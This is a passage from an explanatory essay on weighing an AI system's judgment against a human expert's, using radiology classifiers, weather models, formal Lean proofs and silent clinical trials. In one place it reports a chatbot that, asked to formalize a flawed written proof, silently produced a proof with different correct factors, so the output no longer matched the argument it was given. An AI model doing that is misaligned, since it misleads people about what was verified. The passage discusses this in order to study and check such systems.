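Suppose the shift is a new lung disease that looks unlike ordinary pneumonia, and the radiologist's accuracy also falls, from 85% to 60%. She and the classifier are then each right in half of their disagreements after the shift, but the classifier is still right in 77% of them in familiar conditions. The doctor should therefore side with the classifier unless a shift is certain. If a shift is as likely as not, for example, the classifier is right in about 58% of disagreements.

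The fact that a model might fail in new conditions therefore justifies believing the expert only if there is also reason to think the expert would do better there. A causal account can provide that reason if the relevant causes are still the same, as with a new scanner. The reason is much weaker if the shift affects the mechanism itself, or if nobody has tested the account.

### Shared errors, rare diseases and unequal costs

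In practice, errors are rarely independent. A faint infection is hard for anyone to see, so the classifier and the radiologist will tend to miss some of the same cases. Suppose both are wrong on 4% of films in familiar conditions, instead of the 0.75% that independence implies, while their overall accuracies stay the same. The classifier alone is then right on 11% of films and the radiologist alone on 1%, so the classifier is right in 92% of disagreements instead of 77%. Their agreement is also less reassuring, because when they agree they are right about 95% of the time instead of 99%.

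Shared errors do not change the 29% at which the doctor should switch sources, because that figure depends only on the difference between the two accuracies. They do affect how confident she should be and how strongly a disagreement suggests a shift.

That point assumes that she follows the same source in every disagreement. She can do better by considering which source reported the disease. Suppose 10% of her patients have pneumonia, and each source is as accurate on patients with it as on patients without it. In familiar conditions, if the classifier's result is positive and the radiologist's is negative, the probability of pneumonia is 27%. If the results are the other way round, it is 3%. Pneumonia is probably absent in both cases, so when the radiologist's report is the negative one, she should believe it despite the classifier's better record.

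She may still want to treat the patient. If a missed pneumonia does m units of harm and an unnecessary course of antibiotics does c, treatment is better on average when the probability of pneumonia is above

c / (c + m).

If missing pneumonia is nine times as bad as treating it unnecessarily, the threshold for treatment is a 10% probability of pneumonia. A doctor should then prescribe antibiotics at 27% but not at 3%. If the treatment were a dangerous operation, the threshold might be 60%, and she should not operate at either probability.

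### Questions to ask of a real case

Few people will have all these numbers, but the calculation suggests what they should try to find out:

- Does the record cover cases like this one?
- Did the source earn its record under varied conditions?
- Is the claim a forecast or a recommendation to act?
- How well has this kind of mechanism predicted?
- What does each kind of error cost?

The 95% figure comes from a record on similar cases, although it can be hard to say which cases are similar enough, as the generality problem shows. If the record covers varied conditions, it can also be used to estimate how far accuracy falls after a shift, and whether the change in question matters at all. The 85% figure comes from the mechanism's own record, which also gives some idea of whether that accuracy would hold up.

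It usually makes sense to ask first whether the claim is a forecast or a recommendation, because a record of accurate forecasts may be irrelevant to a recommendation. *AI as an intervention* proposes that developers treat a medical AI system as an intervention that should improve patients' outcomes, and choose what it should predict by working backwards from that aim.

In the asthma case, the models' good record came only from patients who received the usual hospital care, but the proposal was to send patients home. The doctors had a well-supported reason to expect harm, and a patient could die, so the mechanism should have outweighed the predictive record unless a trial of home treatment showed no such harm.

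The pneumonia classifier that could recognize hospitals is a less clear-cut case. A doctor in Indiana needed a diagnosis, so a predictive record was the right kind of evidence, but the pooled score of 0.931 largely reflected the network's ability to tell two other hospitals apart. She should have ignored that score and compared the network with her radiologists on local films. Until someone did this, the radiologists were the safer choice if their own record was reasonable.

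Predicting record heat a few days ahead is purely a matter of forecasting, and the best AI ensembles have a better track record at it than physics-based models, so their forecast should get more weight. For a cyclone stronger than any in the archive, there is no track record to rely on, so the physics-based forecast of its strength should count for more. A city might also prepare for the worse of two forecasts if an unnecessary evacuation would do much less harm than a late one.

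### Claims with no comparable record

Some claims are so unusual that no predictive record exists for them. Suppose an AI system concludes that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere for fifty years would badly weaken the Indian monsoon, and a climate scientist concludes that it wouldn't. Nobody has ever done this, so neither has a record on the question. The system's success at forecasting next week's rain is only weak evidence about a fifty-year intervention.

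Dividing the claim into parts that people have tested can help. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put a large amount of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and the Earth cooled by roughly half a degree for a year or two. This supports the claim that such particles cool the Earth. It is much weaker evidence of what decades of cooling would do to the monsoon, because oceans and plants would have time to respond.

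The number of untested steps matters a great deal. If a conclusion depends on three steps, each with an independent 95% chance of holding, there is an 86% chance that all three hold. With ten such steps, the chance is 60%. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, when he has just broken his leg. The broken leg is a very good reason to overrule the formula, partly because the inference needs only one familiar step.

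If neither source has a short, well-tested argument or a record on similar questions, perhaps nobody should be confident in either conclusion. People who still have to act can choose actions they can reverse, or begin with a small trial that would reveal a mistake early. They can also start keeping a record of each source's predictions. An AI system that had correctly predicted the results of many unpublished climate experiments would deserve more attention on the monsoon than one that had only forecast the weather, though it would be hard to say exactly how much more.

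### Claims that people can check directly

Sometimes people can check a conclusion directly, without relying on a predictive record or a mechanism. If an AI system reports that 8,051 is not prime because it is 83 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication. It doesn't matter how often the system has been wrong before or how it found the factors.

Formal proofs extend this to much harder claims. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in enough detail for a small program to check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with implications for how prime numbers are distributed. He works at Anthropic and found the proof with the help of its model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The proof has about 17 million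 lines, too many for any person to read.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced full confidence that the proof was correct. Volunteers had made four checks:

- The formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors, which dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement and not a similar one.
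- Several separately written checkers accept the proof.

The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof.

This still requires trusting the checker, but the checker is much easier to trust than the AI system. It applies fixed logical rules, and programmers have written versions in different languages that are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. These precautions are worthwhile because Lean has had at least one soundness bug, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions.

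The check applies only to the formal theorem, and people can easily believe more than it supports. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a written proof that relied on the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The chatbot produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the code proved the theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

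Something similar, though less serious, happened with a proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found places where the two differ. In one, the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the code needs five. The researchers claim only that the code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. So a mathematician can be confident of a theorem and still have no good reason to believe the explanation that came with it.

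Even when a claim can be checked, nobody may have checked it yet. Xena notes that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and that nobody had yet tested this code systematically. Mathematicians have retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. Until somebody checks a claim, a reader has to rely on the source's record or on an argument she can follow.

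De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, which an unreadable one does not. This objection is serious if the aim of mathematics is to understand why the primes behave as they do, but it gives little reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Formal checking settles less outside mathematics. A Lean proof about the equation for a drug's concentration would show what follows from the equation, but not whether a patient's body follows it. But doctors have other direct checks. If a CT scan would settle whether the patient has pneumonia and she can safely have one, ordering it is better than arguing about whether to believe the radiologist or the classifier.

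### How the answer changes as evidence comes in

A hospital can test a classifier on its own patients before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, the system runs on new patients, but staff don't see its results, so it can't affect care. Later diagnoses show how often it was right. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, explain that such trials can reveal problems that tests on stored data miss. For example, a model may depend on information that is in the finished record but isn't available when the doctor needs the prediction. They cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

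A model can perform much worse in a silent trial than it did during development. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a 2022 study by Kwong and colleagues in which a model's AUC fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50 in its first silent trial. After the researchers fixed the problems, its AUC was 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

Even a short silent trial can reverse the decision in the worked example. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that conditions at her hospital differ enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 60%. This is just above the 29% threshold, so she should believe the radiologist. The hospital then runs the classifier silently on 20 films, and it is right on 18. That result is about 61 times as likely at 95% accuracy as at 60%, so the probability of such a difference falls below 1%, and she should now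 believe the classifier. Twenty films are enough only because the example allows two possible accuracies. They couldn't distinguish 95% from 88%, or show how accurate the classifier will be when the hospital buys a new scanner.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example from outside medicine. Its researchers built a model to identify people at risk of homelessness so that a rental assistance programme could help them in time. In September 2022 they listed the 100 people with the highest predicted risk, while officials continued to allocate help as before. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the 20% the researchers expected. Only 12 received rental assistance, and the model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing system missed.

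With only 100 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%, but the trial is still good evidence that the model's forecasts hold up on new cases. It cannot show that rental assistance would have kept these people in their homes, since some may have needed a different kind of help. The researchers therefore planned a randomized trial to test the effect of the assistance.

Stress tests provide evidence about conditions that haven't occurred. Developers change the test images in ways that might happen in practice, such as different lighting or scanner settings, and measure how far accuracy falls. Kuhn and Buettner (2025) automated much of this work in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, and their system's recommendations recovered 15% to 25% of the performance that models lost under real shifts. If a stress test showed that the accuracy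 of the classifier in the worked example would fall only to 75% after a shift, the doctor could believe the classifier until the probability of a shift reached 50%, instead of 29%. But a stress test covers only the changes that a person or program included in it.

Once the hospital starts using the system, staff can watch for changes in how often it disagrees with radiologists. In the worked example, they should expect about 9 disagreements in 50 films under familiar conditions and 21 or 22 after a shift. If the first 50 films from a new scanner produce 20 disagreements, the probability of a shift rises from 10% to about 98%. Staff get this warning before anyone knows the correct diagnoses. It doesn't show whether the classifier or the radiologist has become less accurate, so the hospital would still need to follow up some patients.

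*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses disagreement between models in a similar way. The method trains a group of classifiers to agree on the original data and disagree as much as possible on the new data. If they can disagree much more on the new data than on familiar cases, the original data no longer determine the answers very well, and the model may need retraining. The test needs no expert and no correct diagnoses for the new cases.

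Monitoring gets harder once doctors act on a system's results, as in the radiotherapy example. One solution is to hide some of the results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the clinic operator Penda did this when it introduced AI Consult, a language-model tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool and ran it in the background for the rest, without showing them its warnings. Penda could therefore compare what clinicians did after seeing a warning with what they did when the warning was hidden.

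Few organizations seem to have published evidence of this kind. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations about who should be responsible for a model and when to withdraw it, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models. A doctor who relies on a classifier's record should therefore ask when somebody last updated it, and whether the hospital has changed its scanner or software since.
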